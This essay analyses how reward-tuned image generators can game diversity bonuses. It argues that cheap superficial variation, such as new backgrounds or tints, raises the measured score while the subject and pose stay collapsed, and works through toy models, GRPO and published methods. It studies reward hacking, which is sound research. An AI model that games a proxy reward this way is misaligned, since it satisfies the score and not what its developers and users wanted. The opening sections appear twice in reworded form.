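# Superficial variation as a way of gaming diversity bonuses in reward-tuned image generators

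## What a diversity bonus is and which variation counts as superficial

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. If it is given the prompt "a dog" eight times, it usually produces eight rather different dogs. Developers often then tune the network so that its pictures score well on some measure of quality, and the eight dogs tend to look alike afterward. One remedy is a diversity bonus, an extra term in the training reward that is larger when images made from the same prompt differ more.

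The remedy depends on an automatic measure of difference, and a generator can raise that measure with superficial changes. It can put one dog in front of eight backgrounds, or tint the picture eight ways, while keeping the same animal, pose and framing. Training that raises a measured score without achieving what the score's designers wanted is called gaming, or reward hacking.

### From noise to image

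Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Both learn to undo noise. In the flow version, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, set it out, training blends a real picture x₀ with random static x₁:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1

The network receives the blend and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the picture to the static. To make a new image, the program starts from pure static and takes small steps in the opposite direction, using the prompt to guide each prediction. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available flow model used in many tuning experiments, takes 40 steps by default.

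The variety in this process comes from the noise, since different draws lead to different pictures of the same prompt. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) found that the early steps determine the broad kind of picture and the late steps fill in fine detail.

### Reward tuning and the loss of variety

Reward tuning treats the chain of steps as a series of decisions and uses reinforcement learning to make high-reward chains more likely. The reward usually comes from a scoring network, such as PickScore or HPSv2, trained on people's choices between pairs of images. The most relevant method here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models.

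GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, needs randomness during generation so that it can try alternatives, but in a flow model the starting noise fully determines the image. Flow-GRPO therefore adds a controlled amount of fresh noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. Diffusion models can already sample this way.

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the resulting training loop in generic form. For one prompt the model makes a group of G images. The scoring network gives each a reward rᵢ. The program then works out each image's advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

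Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose four images earn rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.11, and the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the steps that produced the last two images more likely and the steps that produced the first two less likely, within a limit on the size of each update. An image is therefore reinforced only if it scores above the group's mean. If all four images earned 0.9, the model would learn nothing from them because every advantage would be zero.

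Nothing in that loop rewards variety, and there is a formal reason to expect variety to shrink. Most versions subtract a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the original model (the Kullback–Leibler or KL penalty, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another). The best possible model under that objective has a known form:

π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

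Here π_ref(x) is the probability the original model gave to image x. If two images were equally likely before tuning and one scores 0.1 higher, the optimum makes that one about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.01. As β goes to zero, all the probability lands on the highest-scoring image. Jena and Taghibakhshi's group proved the unpenalised case as a lemma, and concluded that the collapse comes from maximising expected reward itself, not from defects in particular reward models.

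I would weaken that claim slightly, because the result assumes there is a unique best image, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly, and describes an ideal optimum that a real training run may never reach.

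## What a diversity bonus is and which variation counts as superficial

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Eight requests for "a dog" usually produce eight rather different dogs. Developers often then tune the network so that its pictures score well on some measure of quality, after which the dogs tend to look alike. One remedy is a diversity bonus, an extra term in the training reward that increases with the differences among images generated from the same prompt.

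A diversity bonus depends on an automatic measure of difference, which a generator can raise through superficial changes. For example, it can put the same dog in front of eight backgrounds, or tint the picture eight ways, without changing the dog, its pose or the framing. Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising a measured score without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure.

### From noise to image

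Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Both learn to undo noise. In the flow version, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, set it out, training blends a real picture x₀ with random static x₁:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1

The network receives the blend and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the picture to the static. To make a new image, the program starts from pure static and takes small steps in the opposite direction, with the prompt guiding each prediction. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the flow model in the Flow-GRPO experiments, takes 40 steps by default.

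The variety comes from the noise, since two different draws lead to two different pictures of the same prompt. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) found that the early denoising steps determine the broad kind of picture and the late ones fill in fine detail.

### Reward tuning and the loss of variety

Reward tuning treats the steps that generate an image as a series of decisions and uses reinforcement learning to make high-reward sequences more likely. The reward often comes from a scoring network, such as PickScore or HPSv2, trained on people's choices between images. One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models.

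A flow model needs one change before GRPO can train it. Its starting noise fully determines the final image, but reinforcement learning needs randomness during sampling to try alternatives. Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. Diffusion models can already sample this way.

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the training loop in generic form. For one prompt the model makes a group of G images, and the scoring network gives each a reward rᵢ. The program then works out each image's advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

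Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose four images receive rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.11, and the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the steps that produced the last two images more likely, because they scored above the mean, and the steps that produced the first two less likely. The size of each update is limited.

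Nothing in that loop rewards variety, and there is a formal reason to expect variety to shrink. Many versions subtract a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the original model. (This is the Kullback–Leibler or KL penalty, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The best possible model under that objective has a known form:

π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

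Here π_ref(x) is the probability that the original model gave to image x. If two images were equally likely before tuning and one scores 0.1 higher, the optimum with β = 0.1 makes the higher-scoring image about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.01, it is about 22,000 times as likely. As β goes to zero, all the probability goes to the single highest-scoring image. Jena and colleagues proved this for the case with no penalty and concluded that the collapse comes from maximising expected reward, however good the reward model is.

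That result assumes a unique best image, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, and it describes an ideal optimum that a real training run may never reach. It also doesn't specify which image scores best. That depends on the reward models, which Liu, He and Li (2026) say in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* have built-in preferences for certain styles, compositions and colour schemes. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a single uniform style and pervasive over-exposure as examples of where tuned models end up.

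This loss of variety is called diversity collapse, or mode collapse. Jena and colleagues show it with a prompt for an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn. The original model's six pictures vary in pose and background, but the tuned model's six, made from the same starting noise, hardly do. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* measures the effect by generating 40 images for each of 40 prompts and averaging the distance between images of the same prompt. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with GRPO cut that average from 0.647 to 0.376. The KL penalty raised it only to 0.401.

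The penalty worked better in the Flow-GRPO experiments. Leaving it out caused visual diversity to collapse in the human-preference task, although image quality held up, and a well-chosen β limited the collapse. The two findings are compatible because the penalty's effect depends heavily on β. A strong enough penalty will preserve the original model's variety, but the model will then learn little from the reward.

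### The bonus and its measures of difference

A diversity bonus goes at the problem directly, by changing what training pays for:

total reward = quality + λ × diversity

The weight λ sets how much a unit of difference adds to the reward relative to a unit of quality. The diversity term makes this a set-level reward, because diversity can only be measured across a group of images. Published methods differ in how they divide the bonus among the images. In Liu, Li and colleagues' version, each image's bonus is its average distance from the other images in its group.

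If the worst of the four images above, with a reward of 0.6, lies at distance 0.6 from the other three, and those three are nearly identical, then its average distance is 0.6 and theirs is 0.2. With λ = 1, the totals become 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The worst image now has the highest advantage, so training makes images like it more likely. This is how the bonus should work, provided the distance of 0.6 reflects a difference that somebody wanted.

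To get a distance, the program passes each image through an encoder, a neural network that turns the picture into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Distances between embeddings stand in for visual difference. A few networks recur throughout this literature:

- Inception learned to sort photographs into object categories.
- CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions.
- DINO learned from pictures alone, without captions or category labels.
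- LPIPS is a distance, not an embedding: it compares a network's internal responses to two pictures, layer by layer, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity.
- DreamSim joins embeddings from CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation) and DINO, with further training on human similarity judgements.

The simplest way to turn distances into one score for a set of n images is to average over all pairs:

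D = (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ_{i<j} d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), for example, reports this mean pairwise distance twice, once with LPIPS and once with DreamSim. The average is easy to compute, but it soon rises only slightly as the number of distinct kinds of image grows. If eight images fall into tight clusters, with distance 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters, then two clusters of four give D = 0.57, four clusters of two give 0.86, and eight separate images give 1. Doubling the number of kinds from four to eight therefore adds only 0.14.

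Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that avoids this flattening. It starts from a similarity function k, which gives 1 for a picture compared with itself. The similarities of all pairs fill an n × n matrix K. Let μ₁, …, μ_n be the eigenvalues of K/n, which are never negative and always sum to one. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

VS = exp(−Σᵢ μᵢ log μᵢ)

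The result can be read as an effective number of distinct items. It is 1 when all n images count as identical and n when no two have anything in common, and the three clustered sets above score 2, 4 and 8. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* reports a Vendi Score of 72.7 before GRPO tuning and 36.2 after. A set of 40 images cannot score above 40, so the first figure must pool images from several prompts. The halving is therefore weaker evidence about variety within one prompt than the DreamSim distances are.

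In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such scores for sensitivity to variety (how many categories a set contains), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice in their field, did worse than several alternatives on all three. They used text and simulated vectors in collections of 10,000 items, so the ranking may not carry over to small groups of images. With images too, someone has to decide what the categories are before anyone can count them.

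### When a difference is superficial

Eight pictures show the same brown dog in the middle of the frame, facing the camera. The backgrounds are a beach, a snowfield, a kitchen, a forest, a city street, a red wall, a meadow and a night sky. Is this set diverse?

How diverse the set is depends on the axis of variation, meaning a property along which images of a thing can differ. The eight images have eight different backgrounds but share one pose, breed, framing and camera angle. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) formalise this idea in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*. A bottle, for example, has a material, a shape and a state (open or closed), and a perfectly diverse set would show every value of every attribute at least once. No realistic set can do that, because there are too many attributes and some vary continuously, so whoever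 measures diversity has to pick a few that matter.

Readers can't tell from a single score which kinds of variation it counts. Suppose that similarity gives half a point for a shared pose and half for a shared background. The eight dogs share a pose but have different backgrounds, so every pair has similarity 0.5 and the Vendi Score is about 4.6. Eight dogs in different poses on the same beach would also score 4.6. The original set would score 1 if the similarity function counted only pose, and 8 if it counted only background. Friedman and Dieng present the freedom to choose this function as a strength, since users can specify the kind of diversity they want. With an off-the-shelf encoder, users mostly accept whatever weighting the network has learned.

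Superficial variation is change in colour, background, texture or style that leaves the composition and the rendering of the subject the same, when the prompt required or the user wanted more than that. An illustrator who needs ideas for how a dog might sit, run or sleep gets almost nothing from the eight pictures, but a pet-food company that has settled on its dog and wants to choose a setting gets what it asked for. The images and the score are the same in both cases, but the variation is superficial only for the illustrator.

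Whether a change of colour is superficial also depends on the use. Switching from red apples to green is trivial for a painter who wants different arrangements of apples on a table, but it is much of what someone wants when they ask for varieties of apple. Albuquerque and colleagues include (apple, colour) as one of the pairs in their benchmark, and they also expect a good generator to vary the background when it draws a house. They say that the relevant attributes must suit the use. In their human study, raters judged diversity far more accurately once they knew which attribute to look at.

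This makes the label "superficial" hard to apply. The prompt "a dog" does not show whether the user cares about pose, and a critic who sees the pictures first can always find some way in which they fail to vary. The criticism is convincing only when someone has named the wanted kinds of variation beforehand, or when the request makes them clear. Superficial variation can still be useful, since eight backgrounds are better than one for most purposes. The objection is that the score overstates the set's breadth.

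### Two failures that resemble it

When diversity simply collapses, a model produces the same frontal dog eight times and gets a low score on a reasonable diversity measure. With superficial variation, the dog is still the same but the score is high. The term "reward hacking" can be confusing here because Jena and colleagues and *Taming Preference Mode Collapse* both apply it to collapse itself. A collapsed model exploits the quality reward, while a model that swaps backgrounds exploits the diversity bonus that its developers added to prevent collapse.

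A generator can also raise its diversity score by producing bad images. If the prompt asks for dogs, smeared or half-formed dogs may lie far apart in embedding space, and a stray bicycle may lie far from the dogs. Liu, Li and colleagues warn that low-quality outputs can yield exaggerated diversity signals, so they cap the bonus. Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi Score alongside a measure of quality. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient* distinguishes "semantic collapse", in which an image's content becomes unrecognisable, from "diversity collapse", in which the images in a set become too alike. Its experiments track semantic collapse with prompt-alignment scores.

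Those safeguards do little to prevent cases like the eight dogs. Each picture is sharp and shows a dog, so it should score well on quality and alignment. A ceiling on the bonus limits how much distance can add to an image's reward, but the limit is the same for a new background as for a new pose.

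## Why the cheapest variation earns the bonus

A diversity bonus rewards distance between images, whatever produced it. The kinds of variation a tuned generator learns therefore depend on how much each one lowers the quality reward. A small model shows the trade-off. Its numbers are invented, but the resulting rule is general.

### Cost per unit of distance

Suppose that an encoder's embedding has two blocks. One block, s, describes the subject and composition, and the other, b, describes the background and colour. Each is a vector of length 1, and the encoder gives the subject block a weight of 0.7 and the background block a weight of 0.3. The cosine distance between two pictures x and y (one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings) is then

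d(x, y) = 0.7·(1 − s_x·s_y) + 0.3·(1 − b_x·b_y)

Two pictures of the same dog on unrelated backgrounds are 0.3 apart, and two unrelated dogs on the same background are 0.7 apart. Fully varying the backgrounds in a set therefore adds 0.3 to its mean pairwise distance, and fully varying the subjects adds 0.7.

Now suppose that some dog, in some pose, scores best on the quality reward. Replacing copies of it with a full spread of dogs lowers the average quality reward by 0.8, while a full spread of backgrounds lowers it by 0.05. Training maximises quality plus λ times distance, so varying a property pays only if λ × weight exceeds its cost. In other words, λ has to exceed cost divided by weight:

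- background: 0.05 / 0.3 ≈ 0.17
- subject: 0.8 / 0.7 ≈ 1.14

For any λ between those values, the best policy is to repeat one dog in front of many backgrounds. The table gives the change in total reward relative to a set of identical pictures.

| λ | Background only | Subject only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.73 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| 1.5 | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.65 |

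The encoder in this example is a decent one. It gives the subject more than twice the weight of the background, and a set of different dogs would get a much higher diversity score. The generator still varies the background first because a unit of distance is about seven times as hard to gain from the subject. The encoder's designers would have to raise the subject's weight above 0.94 to reverse this order by changing the encoder alone.

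The same thing happens inside a single GRPO update. For example, a group might contain three identical pictures and a fourth with a new background. The bonus is each picture's average distance from the others, weighted by λ = 0.5. That distance is 0.3 for the fourth picture and 0.1 for each of the others. The fourth picture gains 0.15 from the bonus and loses 0.05 in quality, for a net gain of 0.10, while the others gain 0.05 each. Its reward is above the group mean, so the update makes new backgrounds more likely.

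If the fourth picture has a new dog instead, its average distance is 0.7. It gains a bonus of 0.35 but loses 0.8, ending at −0.45, while the other three gain about 0.12 each because the fourth is farther from them. The update then makes new dogs less likely, although the new dog added more than twice as much distance as the new background.

### The same sets under the Vendi Score

Developers can replace mean distance with the Vendi Score. Friedman and Dieng illustrate it with a similar additive scheme, in which shape and colour each contribute half of the similarity between two items.

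If every pair of four images has similarity k, the matrix K/4 has one eigenvalue of (1 + 3k)/4 and three of (1 − k)/4. One dog on four unrelated backgrounds gives k = 0.7, so one eigenvalue is 0.775 and the other three are 0.075. Their entropy is about 0.78, which gives exp(0.78) ≈ 2.18 effective images. Four unrelated dogs on one background give k = 0.3, so one eigenvalue is 0.475 and the other three are 0.175. The entropy is then about 1.27, which gives 3.56 effective images.

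The score ranks the set of four different dogs well above the set showing the same dog on four backgrounds. But it still counts that second set as more than two distinct images, and an optimiser responds to how much credit a change earns relative to how hard it is to make. Rescaling the score to run from 0 for identical images to 1 for fully distinct ones makes it comparable with mean distance. The same-dog set then gets 0.39, up from 0.30 under mean distance.

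Replacing mean distance with the rescaled Vendi Score widens the range of λ in which only the background varies. Varying the backgrounds now increases the total reward once λ exceeds about 0.13. Adding different dogs then raises the rescaled score by only 0.61, because the varied backgrounds already account for part of the available score, and this gain outweighs the 0.8 loss in quality only when λ exceeds about 1.32. The Vendi Score is a better count of distinct images than mean distance, but in this example it makes the incentive slightly worse.

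### Why changing the subject may cost more

Much of the argument depends on the gap between 0.8 and 0.05. There is fairly good evidence that scoring networks trained on human preferences respond to who is in the picture. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) edited attributes of faces and scored the images under the neutral caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness correlated with scores from the preference-trained models PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. CLIP, the starting point for many such models, did not show the pattern, which suggests that preference training introduced it. Some attributes may be easier to edit cleanly than others, as the paper acknowledges, so it also examines real photographs.

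*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) also found that each reward model it tested consistently favoured certain demographic groups when images differed mainly in race or gender presentation. HPS and ImageReward, another preference-trained scorer, generally ranked images of White people highest. Optimising images for those two models with ReNO, a method that adjusts the starting noise and leaves the generator's weights unchanged, made varied subjects converge on White ones. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) also reports preference patterns in reward models, using a controlled set of prompts about people baking that vary in ethnicity, gender and context. For a prompt such as "a baker", showing people of different races or genders can therefore lower the average reward even when every picture is equally good.

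The evidence on pose and framing comes mostly from the images models produce after tuning. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model tuned with ordinary GRPO gave nearly identical expressions and viewpoints for a prompt about a cute young woman. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026), rewards from an object detector and from a prompt-matching model both led to simpler scenes with the object at the centre. A centred object is presumably easier to detect, so unusual compositions would lose reward.

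These outcomes show which option won, but not by how much. Without a bonus, even a background that scores 0.05 below the best one will eventually disappear, much as the varied backgrounds did in Jena and colleagues' astronaut pictures. The background also affects the reward. Hong and colleagues found that training on HPS produced vibrant backgrounds and striking, oversaturated colours, so a plain grey wall might lower the reward by far more than 0.05.

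That weakens the assumption about how much reward each kind of variation loses, though it needn't change their order. In the model, the reward lost by varying the background would have to rise from 0.05 to 0.34 before varying the subject lost less reward per unit of distance. A generator could also avoid most of the loss by switching among vivid backgrounds, such as a sunset, a neon street and a field of flowers. To measure the losses directly, one could score pairs of images that differ only in pose and pairs that differ only in background, then compare the reward gaps.

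### Raising the weight on diversity

In the model, developers can make the subject vary by setting λ above 1.14. At λ = 1.2, varying both the subject and the background gives a total gain of 0.35, against 0.31 for varying the background alone, and the mean distance rises from 0.3 to 1.

Varying the subject as well as the background lowers the average quality reward by 0.85, compared with 0.05 for varying the background alone. If most of the 0.8 drop from varying the subject reflects a reward model's preference for attractive or White faces, users lose little, but if it reflects awkward poses and badly drawn legs, they lose a lot. The training objective includes only the score, so both cases affect training in the same way.

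A large λ also increases the total reward for smears and stray bicycles, because the subject block counts them as new subjects. Suppose that off-prompt subjects lower the quality reward by only 0.6, because the reward model puts more weight on attractive rendering than on matching the prompt. They would then start to increase the total reward at λ ≈ 0.86, before different dogs did, so a developer who slowly raised λ to get more kinds of dog would get bicycles first.

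Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case in *T-DIG*, training on diversity alone as one test of the parts of their reward. Their system trains a language model to write four prompts for an image generator whose weights stay fixed. The diversity reward is a rescaled Vendi Score, computed with a similarity measure for which a text description specifies the property to compare. With this reward alone, diversity rose from 0.333 to 0.617, but VQAScore, which estimates the probability that an image matches the prompt, fell from 0.865 to 0.228.

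Penalties for poor alignment, long prompts and low preference scores brought VQAScore back to 0.849, with diversity at 0.454. Less than half of the original gain in diversity remained once the images had to follow the prompt. This is evidence about the general risk of overweighting diversity, not about backgrounds specifically. Because Khanuja and colleagues tuned the prompts, it also doesn't show what would happen if the generator's own weights were tuned.

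Penalties, caps on the bonus, and rewards based on clusters of images can all limit the damage from a large λ, but developers still have to choose λ. Its value has no meaning outside a particular setup. HPSv3 scores in the *T-DIG* experiments are around 12, whereas VQAScore runs from 0 to 1, so a λ that dominates VQAScore could be negligible beside HPSv3. The thresholds probably also vary from prompt to prompt. A setting that produces different dogs may produce only different backgrounds for a portrait, if the reward model has stronger preferences about faces.

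Developers can't reliably find the right bonus weight by watching the diversity score. When Liu and colleagues increased the weight on the *DiverseGRPO* bonus, measured diversity rose, but raising it from 3 to 5 added little late in training. They suggest that the model may have reached a balance between exploring and exploiting. The two-part model would also produce a plateau, because distance stays at 0.3 from λ = 0.17 to λ = 1.14. Developers therefore can't tell from a plateau in the score whether the subject has started to vary.

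### What theory says about such rewards

The collapse proof by Jena and colleagues helps to locate what a diversity bonus changes. Training picks a probability distribution p over images x to maximise the average of r(x), with the probabilities summing to one. Introducing a constant ν to enforce that constraint (a Lagrange multiplier) turns the objective into

∫ p(x)·(r(x) − ν) dx + ν

Wherever r(x) is below ν, reducing p(x) to zero improves the result. If r(x) were above ν anywhere, p(x) would grow without limit. So ν must equal the highest reward available, and only images that reach it can have nonzero probability. Randomly switching off parts of the reward network during training, a remedy other researchers had tried, leads to the same outcome because the average over the random choices is another fixed reward with its own best image.

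The proof assumes that each image's reward doesn't depend on the other images. A diversity bonus removes that condition, since a picture of a sleeping dog gets a higher reward when the other pictures show dogs that are awake. The bonus therefore addresses the cause of collapse, but it acts on each property separately. When λ is between 0.17 and 1.14, the bonus is too small to offset the 0.8 lost by changing the subject, so the subject still collapses to the single best option.

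The proof also shows that if several images share the highest reward, any split of probability among them is optimal. Jena and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the reward isn't flat at its maximum. Backgrounds whose rewards differ by only 0.05 are nearly tied, so even a small bonus is enough to favour variety. Superficial variation should therefore appear in features that barely affect the quality reward.

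Whether the result counts as gaming depends on what the user wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that compares two reward functions, which here are the proxy used in training and the true reward. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected proxy and true reward of a policy π, meaning one way for the generator to behave. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

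J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Suppose policy π draws four different dogs on the same beach, and policy π′ draws the same dog on four different backgrounds. With λ = 0.5, the proxy reward is −0.45 for π and +0.10 for π′. An illustrator who needs different dogs prefers π, so the proxy and the illustrator's reward form a hackable pair. For a pet-food company that has already chosen its dog, comparing these two policies reveals no conflict between the proxy and the company's reward.

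Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If its reward covers two of the rooms, increasing that reward can't make the true result worse. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. Leaving things out of a reward is safe only when they don't outweigh what remains. A diversity bonus rarely omits the subject of the image entirely, but the effect can be the same when the subject is harder to vary than superficial features.

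Their main theorem is that two rewards can avoid all such conflicts only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. It applies whenever the available policies include a continuous region, however small. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each situation, and when two linear functions increase in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because they also include such a region.

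The theorem doesn't transfer neatly to diversity bonuses. Skalse and colleagues assume a finite problem in which each step's reward depends only on the current state and action, whereas a diversity bonus depends on a whole group of images. Treating the group as a single output fixes this, but a generator that draws its images independently can't produce every possible distribution over groups, so the continuous region that the theorem requires may be missing. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking. The definition shows that the conflict exists, but explaining why training would move toward the worse side of it requires the argument that superficial variation is easier to produce.

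*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which optimising a proxy counts as reward hacking only if it lowers the true reward below that of a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. If the base is a fully collapsed generator, one dog on eight backgrounds is a slight improvement, so it isn't reward hacking. The untuned generator is the more natural base, and it drew different dogs. Compared with that base, the illustrator has lost variety, though she may still prefer the tuned model if its pictures are much better.

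*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument, which it calls the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a reward reduces many features of an output to one number, so that different behaviours receive the same score, and optimisation then favours whichever is easiest to produce. For example, a distance of 0.3 could come from a new background or from a moderate change of pose. The survey proposes the hypothesis as a framework for many kinds of reward hacking, and the two-part model is one specific case.

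### Where the assumptions matter

The model treats the contributions of subject and background to the embedding as separate and additive, but real encoders mix them. For example, moving a dog from snow to a dim kitchen changes the light on its fur, and an encoder may register part of that change as a different dog. The effective weight of the background would then be higher than 0.3, and the incentive to vary it would be stronger. The incentive would be weaker if the encoder mostly ignored the background whenever a large animal filled the frame.

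Liu and colleagues generated images that shared their early denoising steps and then diverged, and measured the differences with DreamSim. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66 per cent of the change in diversity. About a third therefore came from later steps, after the overall structure was largely fixed. This split resembles the 0.7 and 0.3 in the model, but the comparison is rough because the measurement separates early steps from late ones, and a generator can settle much of a background early on.

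The amounts of reward lost by varying the background and by varying the pose may not be independent either. On a beach, a running dog might score better than a sitting one, so varying the background would also produce new poses with little further loss of reward. This is the most hopeful way for the model to be wrong, because superficial variation would then lead to the kind that users wanted. The dependence could also make it harder to vary both, if each new pose looked right in only a few settings.

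A set also doesn't have to vary a property completely. One odd dog among four makes half of the pairs differ, but loses only a quarter as much reward as changing every dog. If training compares whole sets, as *T-DIG* does, both thresholds halve, to about 0.08 and 0.57. If it gives each image its own average distance, as in the GRPO example above, changing one picture in a collapsed group of four becomes worthwhile at a λ of 0.25 for a new background and 1.71 for a new dog. In both cases, the λ threshold for the background is about a seventh of the threshold for the dog.

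Finally, the thresholds describe a fully optimised policy, and real training stops earlier. Liu and colleagues model the path toward the optimum with an equation from evolutionary theory, in which each kind of image gains or loses share in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below the average:

dw_k/dt = w_k·(r̄_k − average reward)

Here w_k is the share of outputs of kind k and r̄_k is their mean reward. Without a bonus, if two dogs start out equally common, a gap of 0.8 in mean reward makes one a hundred times rarer than the other after about 6 units of training time. For two backgrounds with a gap of 0.05, the same change takes about 92 units. A run that stops between those two times will have lost most of its variety in subjects and kept most of its variety in backgrounds, even before anyone adds a diversity bonus.

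A KL penalty has a similar effect. Suppose β = 0.1 and the original model draws the options being compared equally often. At the optimum, the best dog is about 3,000 times as likely as one that scores 0.8 lower, but the best background is only 1.6 times as likely as one that scores 0.05 lower.

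## Training experiments with diversity bonuses

Three published methods tune an image generator's weights with a reward for differences within a group of images. DiverseGRPO gives more reward to images in small clusters. DRIFT, the method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, gives more to images far from the rest of the group. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adjusts how strongly the model learns from each good image according to how isolated that image is. All three build on GRPO and scored higher than plain GRPO on measures of variety, with similar or better quality scores.

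| | DiverseGRPO | GARDO | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder behind the bonus | DreamSim | DINOv3 | DreamSim |
| What earns more | a smaller cluster | a more distant nearest neighbour | a larger average distance |
| Generators | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux.1-dev | the same two | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium |
| Training reward | PickScore or HPSv3 | object accuracy, text accuracy or HPSv2 | PickScore or HPSv2 |
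| Diversity within a prompt measured with | DreamSim | DINOv3 | DreamSim and CLIP |

None of the three groups recorded which properties of the images varied, as an attribute benchmark such as DivGenBench would require. The evidence on superficial variation therefore has to come from the formulas, the sample images and the disagreements between metrics.

### DiverseGRPO and the size of a cluster

Liu and colleagues start by measuring the DreamSim distance d between every pair of images in a group. They convert each distance into an affinity, exp(−d²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical images and falls toward 0 as the images grow apart. Spectral clustering then treats the images as a network, with affinities as the strengths of the links, and splits the network where the links are weak. An image's bonus depends on the size of the cluster it lands in:

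Eᵢ = √(N / n_k)

Here N is the number of images in the group and n_k is the number in the image's cluster. The total reward is the quality score plus β times Eᵢ. (This β is a bonus weight, like λ in the earlier examples, and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

If one image out of eight sits alone in a cluster and the other seven share another, the lone image earns √8 ≈ 2.83 and the others earn √(8/7) ≈ 1.07 each. The formula doesn't include distance, so the lone image earns 2.83 whether it shows a different dog or the same dog in the snow.

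In the two-part model from the previous section, average distance gave a new dog 0.7 and a new background 0.3, which partly offset the dog's larger loss of quality. The cluster bonus gives both the same lead of 1.76β over the rest of the group. A new background lowers quality by 0.05, so it earns more total reward than the other pictures once β exceeds about 0.03. A new dog lowers quality by 0.8, so it needs a β of about 0.45. The second threshold is 16 times the first, compared with about seven times under average distance.

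Distance still affects which clusters form. If a group contains one new dog and several new backgrounds, and the algorithm makes two clusters, it will probably separate the dog, because the dog lies farther away. This is an advantage over a plain average, but it lasts only while the generator keeps drawing different dogs. Once the generator stops, the algorithm can split the images only by background, lighting and texture.

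The last stage of spectral clustering, k-means, sorts the images into a given number of clusters, k, even if all eight are nearly the same. With k fixed at 2, a slight difference in lighting could put one picture in its own cluster and earn it 2.83. If the program instead estimated k from the data, it could group eight near-duplicates into one cluster, and each would earn 1. Liu and colleagues don't state in the main text how they choose k or the affinity width σ, so it is hard to know how vulnerable their training was to this problem.

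A fixed k would also limit how much variety the bonus can produce. Suppose k is 2 and the generator draws its one dog on a beach half the time and in snow the other half. In a group of eight pictures split evenly between the two settings, every picture gets a bonus of √2. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the bonus cancels and does not encourage further variety.

The size of the bonus is puzzling too. In the main experiments β is 0.7, which gives a lone image a bonus about 1.23 higher than the other seven get. Average PickScores are about 0.88. If the program had added the bonus to the PickScore on those scales, the bonus would have outweighed any plausible difference in quality between two images, yet quality held up. The program probably rescaled the values in some way that the main text doesn't describe.

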